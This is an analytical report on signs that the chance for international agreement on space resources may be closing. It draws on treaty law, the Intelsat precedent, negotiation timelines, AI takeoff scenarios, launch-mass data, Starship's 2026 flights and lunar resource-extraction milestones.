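# Leading indicators that the window for space resource agreements is closing

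## What the negotiating window is and what could signal its end

Space resources are the materials and energy that people can obtain beyond Earth. They include ice in the dark craters near the Moon's poles, regolith (the loose rock that covers the Moon and the asteroids), asteroid metal, and sunlight. Nobody mines any of it on a commercial scale yet. Spacecraft have brought back only scientific samples, from the Apollo and Luna missions of the 1960s and 1970s to the Chinese, Japanese and American probes of recent years.

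States have never settled who may take space resources, who then owns them, or what the taker owes everyone else. The negotiating window is the period in which the states and companies that matter still have reason to accept shared rules on those points. It may stay open for a long time, but there is also an argument that it will close, perhaps early, and in that case anyone who wants an agreement needs advance warning. The window had not obviously closed by June 2026. That month, a few months after the Artemis II crew flew round the Moon, *Today's space race could turn fatal* (Steer, 2026) was still calling on states to agree on new rules.

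### What the Outer Space Treaty leaves open

The basic text is the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. Article II bars "national appropriation" of outer space, including the Moon, by claim of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means. Nobody seriously disputes that this stops a government from annexing part of the Moon. The dispute is over whether it also applies to ice once it has been mined.

The United States holds that the ban covers resources only while they lie in place, so a company may own and sell what it extracts. Other governments disagree. The book chapter *Space Mining* cites Indonesia, which told the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS) in 2021 that non-appropriation and the common heritage of humankind apply to the resources too, and the then head of Russia's space agency, who in 2020 called any attempt to privatise the Moon illegal. Another argument is that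 the ban covers only "national" appropriation, and so binds states but not private firms. Lavigne (2024), in *Is Space the New Wild West of the 21st Century?*, reports that this reading was never entirely satisfactory. One reason to doubt it is that Article VI makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space and requires it to authorise and supervise them.

*Space Mining* works through the standard legal procedure for such disputes. The ordinary meaning of "national appropriation" is no help, because the phrase occurs nowhere else in international law. The rest of the treaty and its stated purpose are compatible with either answer. The 1979 Moon Agreement postponed negotiations on resources, which suggests that the parties had not agreed. The only state practice is the handling of a few lunar samples. The chapter concludes that the treaty does not address property rights in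 extracted material and that the American position is "at least tenable".

Luxembourg's State Council found the same gap when it reviewed the country's plans for a space mining law. As Badreddine (2025) recounts, a state can grant ownership of minerals on Earth separately from the land because it is sovereign over the ground they come from, but space has no sovereign to make such a grant. The Council concluded that the question remained open and that legislators could not count on legal certainty.

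### Why the chance to agree might end

The argument that the window can close has three premises, and they differ a good deal in strength.

States bargain more readily before they know who will win. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, explains why in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), using the example of a race between the United States and China. Either side should prefer a guaranteed 20% of all power and resources to a 20% chance of everything, so both have reason to sign a sharing agreement in advance. Once one side has won, it no longer has that reason.

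The room for a deal shrinks as the outcome of a race becomes more certain. Suppose two powers compete for a fixed stock of resources, the leader expects to take all of it with probability p, and each values a share s at √s (a conventional way to express that the first tenth is worth more than the last). The leader will accept any share of at least p², and its rival any share of at least (1 − p)². The divisions that both prefer to a race therefore span 2p(1 − p) of the stock. This range is half the stock at even odds, 32% at p = 0.8, under 10% at p = 0.95, and zero when the outcome is certain. The square root is an assumption, but any preference for a safe share over a gamble gives the same pattern.

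Early industry also creates owners who could lose from new rules. Good sites are scarce. The ice lies in permanently shadowed craters, mostly near the lunar south pole, and a few crater rims get almost constant sunlight. A company with a working plant in such a place will fight a rule that makes it share access, and its government will probably help. Forethought expects infrastructure in a commons to be hard to remove even where its legal basis is doubtful. Early activity can also affect the law, because later practice can count towards a treaty's meaning if it establishes that the parties agree on that meaning. In 2020, NASA signed contracts to buy small amounts of regolith from four companies, with the stated purpose of creating such practice. *Space Mining* warns that customary law could end up based largely on what one state and its companies do.

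This premise supports less than it seems to. Owners and especially lenders want secure title, and a title is good everywhere only if other states recognize it. Early miners might therefore want an agreement that confirmed what they already held, though they would resist redistribution. Early industry is more likely to make the terms on offer steadily worse for latecomers, long before talks become pointless.

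In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Forethought tentatively considers whether one actor could grow too strong to need a deal. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that controlled the solar system's resources would dominate the world economy without attacking anyone. How much space would add to a leading country's power depends on whether the contest for those resources is winner-takes-all. If a country with 60% of world output could take more than 90% of the solar system, its lead would become supremacy, whereas a 60% share would only entrench the dominance it already had.

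Forethought weighs four objections to the idea that one country could outgrow all the others on Earth, and those about trade and the spread of technology apply most directly to space. A country with less than half of world output faces a trading bloc of everyone else, and that bloc can grow faster. Technology also spreads to rivals, who can buy a robot and take it apart. Forethought concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading.

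The Effective Altruism Forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* gives a more alarming estimate, that a rival who started building solar collectors four years late would need about eighty times the pioneer's initial investment to catch up. A commenter replied that no capable power would wait a year when the penalty for delay is so large. Another suspected that growth on Earth alone could give one actor a decisive lead. That would close the window without any unusual activity in space, so an observer who watched only rockets would miss it.

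Only the premise about growth depends on very advanced AI and robotics, and it is the most speculative of the three. Uncertainty about the winner can fade, and owners can become entrenched, at the ordinary pace of a space programme.

### The case against early rules

One respectable argument for waiting rests on the Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can steer it easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time they can see the effects, the technology is so embedded that changing course is slow and expensive. Space mining is still at the early stage. Nobody knows which resources will be profitable, what damage extraction will do, or whether the first miners will be companies, states or largely autonomous machines.

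*Space governance*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives two versions of the worry. Pushing for rules now might lock in a worse framework than people could devise later, or later events, especially the arrival of transformative AI, might undo the early rules. The two are in tension, since rules that are undone lock nothing in. But a supporter of early rules has to answer both by showing that the rules would last long enough to matter and still be open to correction.

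The usual proposal is to make space resource agreements temporary. Forethought suggests norms on off-world resources that expire or take effect only under stated conditions. The best precedent is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) traces its origins.

In August 1962 the US Congress passed the Communications Satellite Act, which set up a private company, COMSAT, to build a global system with other countries. The US government had not yet discussed the idea with any of them. Two years later the United States, a group of European states, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and could never drop below 50.5%, but for fourteen kinds of important decision it needed a further 12.5%. Canada, Japan and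 Australia had only 8.5% between them, so some of the European states had to consent.

In return for these favourable terms, the United States promised to renegotiate, and it kept that promise. A conference opened in February 1969, and the definitive agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped the American vote at 40%, took the management of the system away from COMSAT and created a procedure for separate regional systems. The parties had not needed to settle the long-term arrangements before they started, and their satellites already covered every continent by 1969.

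The 1964 case is limited as a precedent for space mining because everyone in those negotiations expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans could accept weak terms and wait. If industry in space compounds, waiting favours the leader, who will have less reason each year to keep a promise to renegotiate in ten years. Interim rules for space resources would therefore need a default that stays in force if the later talks fail. The Moon Agreement shows that postponement achieves little by itself, since it also left the resource question for later and the major space powers never joined.

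Intelsat also complicates the premise about uncertainty. The United States signed even though it was already the clear winner in satellite technology and the Europeans had dropped the idea of a rival system as beyond their means. It wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and it needed other countries to host ground stations and agree on radio frequencies. That dependence kept the window open after the uncertainty had gone. It is unclear whether a state with mines on the Moon would depend on others in a similar way, but this may matter more than who is ahead.

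### Lead time against negotiating time

Economists classify statistics by when they change relative to a recession. Building permits tend to fall beforehand, industrial production falls along with the economy, and the average spell of unemployment lengthens afterwards. Similarly, a leading indicator for the negotiating window changes before the window closes, a coincident indicator as it closes, and a lagging indicator afterwards. The strongest space power's permanent withdrawal from resource talks would be a coincident indicator. Formal protests against an exclusive mining zone already in operation would probably be a lagging one. Economists can check their classifications against dozens of recessions, but no one has observed this window closing. Calling any sign "leading" therefore depends on a claim about how the window would close, which could be wrong.

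To be useful, an indicator must also move early enough for states to reach an agreement before the window closes. Any delay in noticing the signal, or in persuading governments to act on it, reduces the time left to negotiate.

Historical values of N vary widely. In the table, the timing for the Outer Space Treaty starts with the UN declaration of December 1963, from which the negotiators took Article II almost word for word.

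| Agreement | Start | Signature | Entry into force | N to signature | N to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty | May 1958 | December 1959 | June 1961 | 1.6 years | 3.1 years |
| Intelsat, interim | August 1962 | August 1964 | August 1964 | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |
| Intelsat, definitive | February 1969 | August 1971 | February 1973 | 2.5 years | 4.0 years |
| Outer Space Treaty | December 1963 | January 1967 | October 1967 | 3.1 years | 3.8 years |
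| Law of the Sea Convention | December 1973 | December 1982 | November 1994 | 9.0 years | 20.9 years |

A sign that appears five years before the window closes would leave enough time to negotiate any of the first four agreements, but not one like the Law of the Sea. Ten years would be just enough time to reach a signature at the Law of the Sea pace, with entry into force still more than a decade away. If the window closed at the end of 2040, negotiators working at the Intelsat pace could begin as late as the end of 2038, while those working at the Law of the Sea pace should have begun around the start of 2020.

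It is not obvious which row is the right comparison, because the negotiations differed in size and in how much they had to settle. Twelve states negotiated the Antarctic Treaty, and they set territorial claims aside instead of ruling on them. Intelsat was quick for related reasons. The group was small, the Europeans bargained as a bloc, and the hardest disagreements could wait. The Americans also wanted a quick success in the space race and wanted to forestall a private monopoly by the telephone company AT&T. They kept the talks out of the UN, partly because they feared Soviet delay. The Law of the Sea conference had more than 150 participants and covered almost every use of the ocean, including seabed mining, where money was directly at stake.

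Negotiating over space resources in COPUOS looks more like negotiating over the sea than over Antarctica, because COPUOS has more than a hundred members and decides by consensus. Its working group has been drafting principles on space resources since 2021. According to The Space Review, several other initiatives are running in parallel, including the US-led Artemis Accords. A smaller group could move faster, but its agreement would bind fewer of the actors that matter. The Moon Agreement entered into force in 1984, less than five years after its adoption, which is reasonably fast, but the leading space powers still have not accepted its rules.

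AI might shorten N. Forethought expects AI systems to help broker agreements and verify compliance, but it also notes that new treaties and institutions can take years, and that even superintelligence might not speed them up much. Drafting is seldom the slow part. The Law of the Sea took 21 years, nearly twelve of them after it was signed.

### Fast and slow takeoff

"Takeoff" is the usual word for the move from AI that matches human researchers to AI far beyond them. A fast takeoff takes about two years or less, and a slow one takes a decade or more, though writers draw these lines in different places.

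Both definitions concern software. Physical industry is on a different timeline, so Forethought distinguishes a technology explosion, in which AI systems doing research compress decades of discovery into years, from an industrial explosion, in which AI and robots take over the work of building more factories, power plants and robots. Human labour would then no longer limit growth, and Forethought thinks output could double every few years or even every few months. It expects a fairly gradual start, because people must help build the first capable robots, and less acceleration wherever research depends on slow or expensive experiments. Mining on the Moon or an asteroid surely falls into that category, since testing the equipment requires a launch and a journey, and the tests often fail.

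A fast takeoff in software can happen alongside slow growth in industry. Governments might then learn within two years who is going to lead, and stop bargaining while the Moon still held only a few landers. Indicators in space would change too late to warn of this, so the warning would have to come from indicators in AI. It is less likely, but possible, that ordinary automation and cheap launch could build up a space industry while AI research progressed gradually. Launches, landings and tonnes processed would then be a reasonable guide to how soon the window might close. If software and industry both moved fast, all the indicators would change at about the same time. If both moved slowly, the main danger would be that owners gradually became entrenched.

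Faster development shortens L but leaves N roughly unchanged. If a sign would give ten years' notice at today's pace and development then runs s times faster, the lead time falls to 10/s years. That leaves enough time for a two-year negotiation if s is below 5, a 3.1-year negotiation if s is below about 3.2, and a nine-year negotiation if s is below about 1.1. This estimate is rough, because better software does not speed up spacecraft already on their way to an asteroid. But even a modest acceleration would leave too little time for a broad treaty if negotiations began only when the sign appeared.

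### Questions to put to any sign

A number that rises every year may have little to do with whether states will still negotiate. Six questions help separate the useful indicators from the rest.

- What does it measure? A sign should connect to uncertainty about the winner, to owners with something to lose, or to growth that frees an actor from needing others. Activity in space is a weak proxy for all of these.
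- What is its present value? Without a baseline and a date, nobody can tell a change from noise.
- What is its lead time? The answer has to be a number of years, even a rough one, so that it can stand beside N.
- What false alarms does it produce? Space programmes have a long record of announced bases and mines that nobody built. A sign that goes off every few years teaches governments to ignore it.
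- Who could distort it? Companies that need investors have reason to overstate their progress, and a state seeking a quiet lead has reason to understate it. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* imagines a builder of solar collectors posing as an asteroid miner, though its author puts only about 20% on anyone managing this, and not for long. A commenter objected that such a project would need a research effort larger than Apollo, which is hard to hide.
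- How does it read under each takeoff speed? The same launch figure could mean fifteen years of warning in a slow takeoff and none in a fast one, if the decisive change had already happened in a data centre.

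## Mass launched to orbit and the arrival of Starship

The total mass of payloads launched into orbit each year is an obvious warning sign to track, because anything that mines the Moon or an asteroid has to leave Earth first, but hardly any of that mass has to do with mining. Launches are hard to hide, so outsiders can count them. The total grew fast in 2025 because of internet satellites. It seems to have slackened in 2026, just as Starship, the largest rocket ever built, reached orbit for the first time.

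### The count and its growth rate

The astronomer Jonathan McDowell keeps a public catalogue of everything launched into space. *Satellite statistics*, on his website Jonathan's Space Pages, gives 2,539 tonnes of payload for 2024, a record at the time. The site now gives 3,194 tonnes for 2025, 26% more. At that growth rate, the payload mass launched each year would double every 3.0 years.

Two annual totals are weak evidence of a trend, but ten-year figures support it. The consultancy BryceTech, in *Smallsats by the Numbers 2026* (2026), puts the mass launched from 2016 to 2025 at 10,187 tonnes, including 2,711 tonnes in 2025. If the annual total had grown at a constant rate throughout the decade, those figures would imply growth of about a third a year. By that standard, 26% is ordinary or slightly slow.

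BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches 2025 Year in Review* gives a total of 2,712,023 kg for 2025, which is 482 tonnes (15%) lower than McDowell's. The two sources count almost the same number of spacecraft (4,544 and 4,526), so the difference must come from the masses they assign. Most of these spacecraft are Starlinks, the internet satellites that SpaceX builds and launches for itself. BryceTech estimates a mass where the operator discloses none, and it notes that Starlink shifted back to lighter satellites in 2025. Via Satellite's *BryceTech Report Shows SpaceX Accounted for 50% of Launches in 2025* (2026) reports 122 Starlink launches that year. With about 26 satellites per launch, a difference of 150 kg in the assumed mass of each satellite would explain the whole gap.

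Starship, SpaceX's new rocket, may be another part of the explanation. Aviation Week's *SpaceOps* (2026) reports that McDowell's launch count for 2025 includes three Starship tests that stopped just short of orbit. McDowell's tonnage counts the old Space Shuttle orbiters as payload. If it also counts Starship's upper stage, those three tests would add several hundred tonnes, but neither source shows whether it does. McDowell's figure for American payloads in 2025 has also changed, from 2,921 tons in the annual review that Aviation Week covered to 2,712 tonnes now. Anyone who uses mass to orbit as an indicator should therefore use a single data series and give little weight to changes smaller than about 10%.

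### SpaceX's share and who has to agree

SpaceX carried 82% of the world's payload mass in 2025 by BryceTech's count, and no other launch provider carried as much as 10%. McDowell credits the United States with 85% of the tonnage in 2025 and about the same share in the first nine months of 2026, when China had 10%.

Rules on space resources that the United States rejected would thus not cover most of the world's launch capacity. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes Washington answerable for what SpaceX does, so if Washington accepted the rules, its licensing decisions could apply them to most of the mass now launched from Earth. China also has to be included in the negotiations because, although it launches little mass, it reaches the Moon on its own rockets and needs nobody's permission to mine there. SpaceX has no seat in COPUOS, where only states negotiate, but an American delegation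 would probably not sign terms that the company had told it were unworkable.

Even with such a lead, the United States may still need a deal if it depends on others, as Intelsat showed. Starlink creates such a dependence, because SpaceX needs each country's permission to sell its service there. It is unclear whether governments would ever use that permission to bargain over lunar ice.

SpaceX's share of the mass launched to orbit fell from 86% in the first quarter of 2026 to 67% in the second, according to BryceTech's *Bryce Briefing 2026 Q1* (2026) and *Bryce Briefing 2026 Q2* (2026). Elon Musk had forecast a higher share in response to BryceTech's report on the second quarter of 2025. He said SpaceX would probably carry more than 95% once Starship was flying often with real payloads, which he expected the following year, and perhaps 98% in 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk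 says SpaceX could control nearly all orbital payloads by 2027*.

Rivals are making some progress with reusable rockets. The OECD's *Shifting market dynamics in the space economy* records that Blue Origin landed the booster of its New Glenn rocket in 2025, and that a Chinese state-owned company recovered a Long March 10B first stage with a net at sea in 2026, a first for China. States have the most reason to share while nobody knows who will lead, so the leader's share of mass launched may deserve more attention than the total mass. If that share rose to 95% and stayed there for two or three years, it would remove much of the remaining doubt about who will lead in launch, though not in mining.

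### What Starship did in 2026

Starship has a 33-engine booster, called Super Heavy, that lifts an upper stage, usually called the ship, which goes on to orbit. SpaceX plans to recover both stages by flying them back to the launch tower, where two mechanical arms catch them. This reusable version should carry up to 100 tonnes, according to Scientific American (2026).

The third version of Starship first flew on 22 May 2026. On the next flight, in July, the ship followed a suborbital path and released 20 new V3 Starlink satellites, while the booster exploded as it hit the Gulf of Mexico (Cameron and Kovac, 2026, *SpaceX launches Starship on successful test flight*). The ship came down intact and on target in the Indian Ocean, and SpaceX recovered it for inspection.

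Starship first reached orbit on Flight 14, on 28 September. Foust (2026) reports in *Starship (finally) reaches orbit* that one of the ship's six engines shut down during the ascent, and SpaceX announced that it would skip orbit. Controllers then decided that the remaining engines were healthy enough to continue. A 19-second burn put the ship into a roughly circular orbit at about 275 km, and it released 26 V3 Starlinks, all of which worked. As a precaution, SpaceX cut the flight from about six orbits to fewer than two. It did not try to recover either stage. The booster splashed down in the Gulf as planned, and the ship made a soft landing in the Pacific before it toppled over and exploded.

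On Flight 15, launched on 13 November, SpaceX meant to catch both stages. The ship again reached orbit, released 26 satellites and flew back to Texas, where the tower caught it on 14 November, about 22 and a half hours after launch. Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026) confirms that this was the first catch of a ship. The booster did not make it back to the tower. SpaceX said low fuel had ended its return burn early, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Catches Starship as Flight 15 Booster Diverts Offshore* (2026). Dinner (2026), in *SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test*, reports a controlled splashdown, but a second EconoTimes article, *Starship Flight 15 Catches Ship as Super Heavy Explodes Before Splashdown* (2026), says the booster exploded first. No report of a sixteenth flight had appeared by early December.

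SpaceX has shown that the rocket can deliver a payload and that the ship can return, but it has not yet flown a ship twice. It recovered three boosters of the first version and reused two of them, as Dinner notes, but has not recovered one of the current version. Nor has it shown the rapid reuse that would make launches cheap and frequent, with either stage flying again within days and without a long overhaul. In September, Musk expected to refly both stages at the end of 2026 "or, more likely, early next year", and to achieve rapid reuse during 2027. These dates may slip, since Musk first promised the catch attempt for Flight 14 and then put it off, and NASA's inspector general has warned that Starship may not be ready in time for the agency's Moon landings.

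A few Starship test flights matter so much because of how much the rocket could lift. At 100 tonnes each, 32 flights in a year, or one every eleven days, would lift as much as the whole world launched in 2025 (28 flights by BryceTech's lower count). SpaceX flew the smaller Falcon 9 165 times that year with an average load of 13.5 tonnes. If Starship ever flew that often with full loads, it would lift 16,500 tonnes a year, about five times the 2025 world total. At 26% annual growth, the world total would take seven years to reach that level.

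Starship's current pace is far below that. The four flights between May and November came about 58 days apart, or roughly six a year. They carried only SpaceX's own satellites, so no outside customer has yet tested the price of launching a tonne on Starship.

### A lull that may be false

Tonnage alone showed little sign of this in 2026. McDowell's running total for the year was 2,121 tonnes. The table is undated, but its date can be estimated from the launch count. Jonathan's Space Pages list 226 orbital attempts at about the same point. BryceTech counted 153 launches in the first half of the year, and at that pace the 226th would fall around 24 September.

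Scaled up to twelve months, the 2026 total comes to about 2,900 tonnes, 9% less than in 2025. That overstates the fall, because launches in 2025 were concentrated towards the end of the year. According to BryceTech's quarterly figures, only about 70% of the 2025 mass had been launched by 24 September. If 2026 follows the same pattern, its total will be about 3,035 tonnes, 5% less than in 2025.

There are good reasons to doubt that a small drop after years of rapid growth marks the end of the boom. BryceTech's own series was still 6% higher in the first half of 2026 than in the same months of 2025, with an 18% increase in the first quarter and a 2% decrease in the second. The company warns in *Global Orbital Space Launches Q2 2026* (2026) that quarterly totals now depend more on the schedules of a few satellite constellations than on general demand for access to orbit.

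On 25 August SpaceX flew its last Starlink mission on a Falcon 9 from Florida, the 260th in seven years according to FOX 35 Orlando's *SpaceX ends Falcon 9 Starlink launches from Florida as Starship era begins*. Later Starlink missions from Florida are to use Starship, which has not yet flown from there. An analyst quoted in WDBO's *SpaceX Ends Falcon 9 Starlink era in Florida* expects its first Florida launch early in 2027. If so, SpaceX will have given up part of its old capacity several months before the replacement is ready.

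A month without Starlink launches from Florida could account for nearly half of the drop in mass launched to orbit. The July issue of Jonathan's Space Report (2026), McDowell's newsletter, lists three Starlink launches from Florida in June, each carrying 29 satellites. At about 0.6 tonnes per satellite, BryceTech's 2025 average for all spacecraft, those launches carried about 50 tonnes in total. By 24 September, the 2026 total was about 110 tonnes below the probable 2025 total for the same date. This estimate is rough because June may not have been a typical month and the figures come from two different catalogues.

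The rest probably has a similar cause. Since early in the year, SpaceX had planned to cut Falcon launches to between 140 and 145, from 165 in 2025. Digital Today (2026) links this to the transition to Starship, not to any problem with Falcon 9. The actual slowdown was milder. Falcon 9 made its hundredth flight of the year on 25 August (*SpaceX's final Falcon 9 Starlink launch from Florida creates gorgeous 'jellyfish'*, 2026), a pace of 154 a year.

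The move from Falcon 9 to Starship lowered the total somewhat, while potential launch capacity rose over the same months. It is uncertain how much of that potential will be realized. If Starship flies every week or two by late 2027, the 2026 dip will have been misleading, because capacity was growing. If it still flies only every two months, the dip will have reflected a real loss, because SpaceX will have given up working capacity for a rocket that was not ready. An observer in September could not have distinguished these cases by tonnage alone, but the record of catches and reflights makes it possible.

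### What the total leaves out

BryceTech classes 83% of the spacecraft launched in 2025 as communications satellites, 10% as remote sensing and 1% as scientific. Satellites lighter than 1,200 kg made up 85% of the mass. Nearly all of this mass stays in low orbit, and only for a short time. By late December 2025, 1,391 of the 10,801 Starlinks launched had already burned up, mostly because SpaceX retired them. Much of this tonnage only replaces worn-out satellites, whereas a mine or a factory would stay in place and add to what was already there.

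Communications satellites matter here mainly because they fund the rockets. Starlink gives SpaceX a reason to fly every few days, and rockets built to launch it can also carry mining equipment. But the total mass launched to orbit can double without any more reaching the Moon, and it can stay flat while the satellites improve. Dinner reports that one Starship load of 26 V3 Starlinks adds as much network capacity as ten Falcon 9 launches of the older satellites.

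More relevant measures exist, though nobody publishes them together. The most direct is the mass that lands on the Moon in working order. Neither BryceTech's reports nor McDowell's summary tables include it, but the launch record limits how many landers could have been sent. In 2026, up to late September, only two of 227 orbital attempts sent anything more than 150,000 km from Earth. One was Artemis II in April, which did not land, so at most one launch in that period could have carried a lunar lander. Announcements are a poor guide by comparison. In July, Ars Technica's *Rocket Report* (2026) reviewed twenty launches and landings that it had listed in January as the year's most exciting, and found that only Artemis II had taken place.

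In-orbit refuelling would be an earlier sign. A Starship that reaches low orbit with a full load has burned nearly all its propellant, so it must refuel from tankers before going on to the Moon. SpaceX has not yet transferred propellant between ships. Only two of Starship's fifteen flights reached orbit, and each involved a single ship. Once refuelling works, tonnage statistics will need careful reading, because a catalogue that counted the transferred propellant as payload would show a sharp rise. If one lunar landing took ten tanker flights of 100 tonnes each, the propellant alone would equal almost a third of the mass launched in 2025.

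Price per kilogram indicates who can afford to try extracting space resources. The OECD puts the world launch market at $12–16 billion. Dividing that by the 2.7 to 3.2 million kg launched in 2025 gives an average of $3,800 to $5,900 per kilogram. This figure is crude because SpaceX flies most of its missions for itself. If the market estimate omits those flights, outside customers pay much more. Price is also a late indicator, because a company with four fifths of the traffic can cut its costs steeply without lowering its prices.

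| Measure | Reading in late 2026 | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Mass landed on the Moon | No regular series; at most one launch from January to late September could have carried a lander | A single large lander would multiply it overnight |
| Launches beyond 150,000 km | 2 of 227 attempts from January to late September | Includes crewed flights and science missions |
| Propellant moved between ships in orbit | None | A demonstration for NASA need not lead to industry |
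| Second flights of a Starship upper stage | None | A ship rebuilt over many months would still count |
| Average price per kilogram to orbit | Roughly $3,800 to $5,900 | Costs can fall while prices stay up |

Permits come earlier than any of these indicators. The *Record of Decision for SpaceX Starship-Super Heavy Launch Vehicle* sets out the US Federal Aviation Administration's completed environmental decision on Starship launches and landings at a pad in Florida. A company needs such approvals before it can fly, and it has little reason to seek permission for many more flights than it hopes to make. But the approvals only show what the company intends, and companies in this industry plan far more than they have achieved.

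### Data centres in orbit

New demand for AI data centres in orbit could make the launch statistics much larger and harder to interpret. In January 2026 SpaceX applied to the US Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American satellites, for permission to operate up to a million satellites as data centres. Orbit is attractive because some orbits get almost continuous sunlight, which can power the satellites without a power station or grid connection. According to Foust, these satellites are one of the things SpaceX needs Starship for.

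The figure of a million satellites is hard to take literally. If each weighed one tonne, together they would weigh as much as 313 years of launches at the 2025 rate and would fill 10,000 Starships. If each also lasted five years, SpaceX would have to launch 200,000 tonnes a year to replace them, on more than five flights a day. At 26% annual growth, the world would reach that annual tonnage in 18 years. Satellite operators often apply for far more satellites than they build, because an application costs little and keeps options open. SpaceX also had a reason to impress investors, since by May it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

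Even a hundredth of the plan, or ten thousand one-tonne satellites, would weigh three times as much as everything launched in 2025. A business on that scale would pay for the frequent flights that lunar industry needs and cannot yet finance. Computing in orbit also uses a space resource itself, because it runs on sunlight collected in space. The best orbits for it are limited, and early operators could crowd out later ones long before anyone digs on the Moon. In that case mass to orbit, now only a distant proxy, would directly measure how fast one company was occupying orbits that others might want.

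The same growth could be a false alarm for mining. Demand for AI might raise tonnage tenfold while the Moon stayed almost empty. An observer would have to subtract the mass of the data centres, as one already must with Starlink, and look at what remains. SpaceX's plan to build such satellites in a factory on the Moon would connect demand for data centres to lunar mining, and the case for it depends on how much of a factory can be made from lunar material.

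### How much warning launch mass gives

In a slow takeoff, rising launch tonnage should give years of notice. Suppose lunar industry becomes practical for a large power once the world launches ten times the mass it did in 2025, or about 32,000 tonnes a year. Launch mass would reach that level in ten years if it grew 26% a year, in under six years at 50%, and in a little over three if it doubled every year. Nobody knows the right threshold. If it were three times the 2025 mass, 26% growth would reach it in less than five years.

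Only the ten-year case leaves enough time for a treaty that takes as long to reach signature as the Law of the Sea did, and governments would lose part of any lead time waiting for clear data. The two catalogues differ by 15%, and a change of rocket can shift a year's total by several per cent, so it would take two or three years of data to tell real acceleration from noise. To use all of the lead time, governments would have to respond to the first reflights and the first refuelling in orbit, before the annual totals confirmed a trend.

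Launch mass would be an unreliable indicator in a fast AI takeoff. If AI can design and run a seed factory (the initial equipment from which a larger industry grows), little mass would have to leave Earth. A factory of 100 tonnes would be 3% of the mass launched in 2025, less than the likely drop between 2025 and 2026, and nobody could pick it out of the annual total. The tankers would be more visible, but SpaceX's work for NASA's lunar programme will also need tankers, so their flights would not show what they were for. A flat curve would therefore not be reassuring, because a few dozen flights a year that had seemed to serve other purposes might already provide all the lift required.

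Even then, there would probably be some warning. Machines for the lunar surface need testing there, so several small landings should come before the decisive one. A careful observer could notice them, but perhaps only a year or two ahead, which is less time than even the Outer Space Treaty took. That estimate may be too pessimistic, depending on how well machines can already dig, refine and build without people.

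## Extracting and processing material in space without people

Machines have picked up loose rock on the Moon and on asteroids, and one has made oxygen on Mars. None has yet mined ice, smelted metal or supplied another mission from local material. Engineers use the term in-situ resource utilization (ISRU) for making useful products from material found where a mission lands. ISRU is a more specific indicator than launch mass, because most of the mass put into orbit is satellites, while the only reason to build an oxygen plant on the Moon is to use lunar resources.

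The path from prospecting to industry has six steps, and outsiders can check how far anyone has got.

| Step | What would count | Reached by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Locate a deposit | Measurements on the spot of how much there is, how deep and in what form | Not for lunar ice, which no lander has measured in the ground |
| Collect material | A machine gathers it and keeps it | Yes, in kilograms from the Moon and grams from asteroids |
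| Process a sample | A machine turns local material into a product | Only with Martian air |
| Run for months unattended | Steady output with few human commands | No |
| Supply another mission | Somebody else's spacecraft or crew uses the product | No |
| Return more mass than was delivered | Output exceeds the weight of the plant | No |

Missions can take these steps out of order or skip some. The Mars experiment could skip prospecting and digging because the Martian air is much the same everywhere.

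### Mass payback, worked on a real machine

The mass payback ratio is the mass of product a plant makes divided by the mass of equipment delivered to make it. At a ratio of 1, a plant whose product stays on site has saved a mass of cargo equal to the mass of its equipment.

MOXIE, an oxygen generator about the size of a microwave oven, is the only machine beyond Earth with a payback ratio worth calculating. It travelled to Mars on NASA's Perseverance rover, where it filtered and compressed the thin air, heated it to around 800 °C and used electricity to split the carbon dioxide into oxygen and carbon monoxide. Between April 2021 and August 2023 it ran 16 times and made 122 grams of oxygen, according to JPL's *NASA's Oxygen-Generating Experiment MOXIE Completes Mars Mission* (2023). Its best rate was 12 grams an hour, twice NASA's goal. MOXIE weighed 17.1 kg, so its payback ratio was 0.122/17.1,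 or 0.7%.

That is mostly because MOXIE produced oxygen for only short periods. According to MIT, which led the project, each run took a few hours of warming up and then about an hour of production, after which MOXIE released the oxygen back into the air. Running continuously at 12 grams an hour, it would have made its own weight in oxygen in 1,425 hours, or 59 days.

That overstates MOXIE's performance, because the rover supplied its electricity. MOXIE drew about 300 watts. A nuclear generator of the type on Perseverance weighs about 45 kg and produces about 110 watts, so an independent plant would need three and weigh 152 kg in total. It would then take 12,700 hours, or 17 months, to reach a ratio of 1. Adding equipment to liquefy and store the oxygen, which JPL says is the next thing to build, would make it take longer.

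*Review of carbon dioxide removal and recycling in space* estimates that a human mission would need MOXIE's technology at 100 to 200 times the scale, or 0.6 to 2 kg of oxygen an hour. *Designing the bioproduction of Martian rocket propellant* puts the methane and liquid oxygen for a crew's ascent from Mars at about 30 tons, and the initial payload needed to ship that from Earth at 500 tons. Oxygen makes up more than three quarters of such propellant by mass, so a plant producing 2 kg an hour would have to run for about 16 months, with nobody there to repair it, to make enough for one ascent.

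### Looking for lunar ice

NASA's Polar Resources Ice Mining Experiment 1 (PRIME-1) was meant to make the first measurement of ice in the ground near a lunar pole. It consisted of a drill, TRIDENT, and a mass spectrometer to identify gases. The drill was to go one metre down and bring up soil for the spectrometer, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *IM-2 Mission Ends Less Than A Day After Lunar Landing*. Both instruments flew on Athena, a lander from the American company Intuitive Machines.

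Athena reached the Mons Mouton plateau on 6 March 2025. CBS News reports that shortly before touchdown its autonomous guidance began steering to one side, presumably to avoid boulders or another hazard, and it came down in a crater. It ended up on its side, and the mission was over in less than 13 hours. In that time the drill extended, rotated, hammered and switched on its heater when technicians on Earth commanded it to. But Athena could not drill for ice, and NASA believes the gases the spectrometer detected came from the spacecraft's propellant and traces of Earth water.

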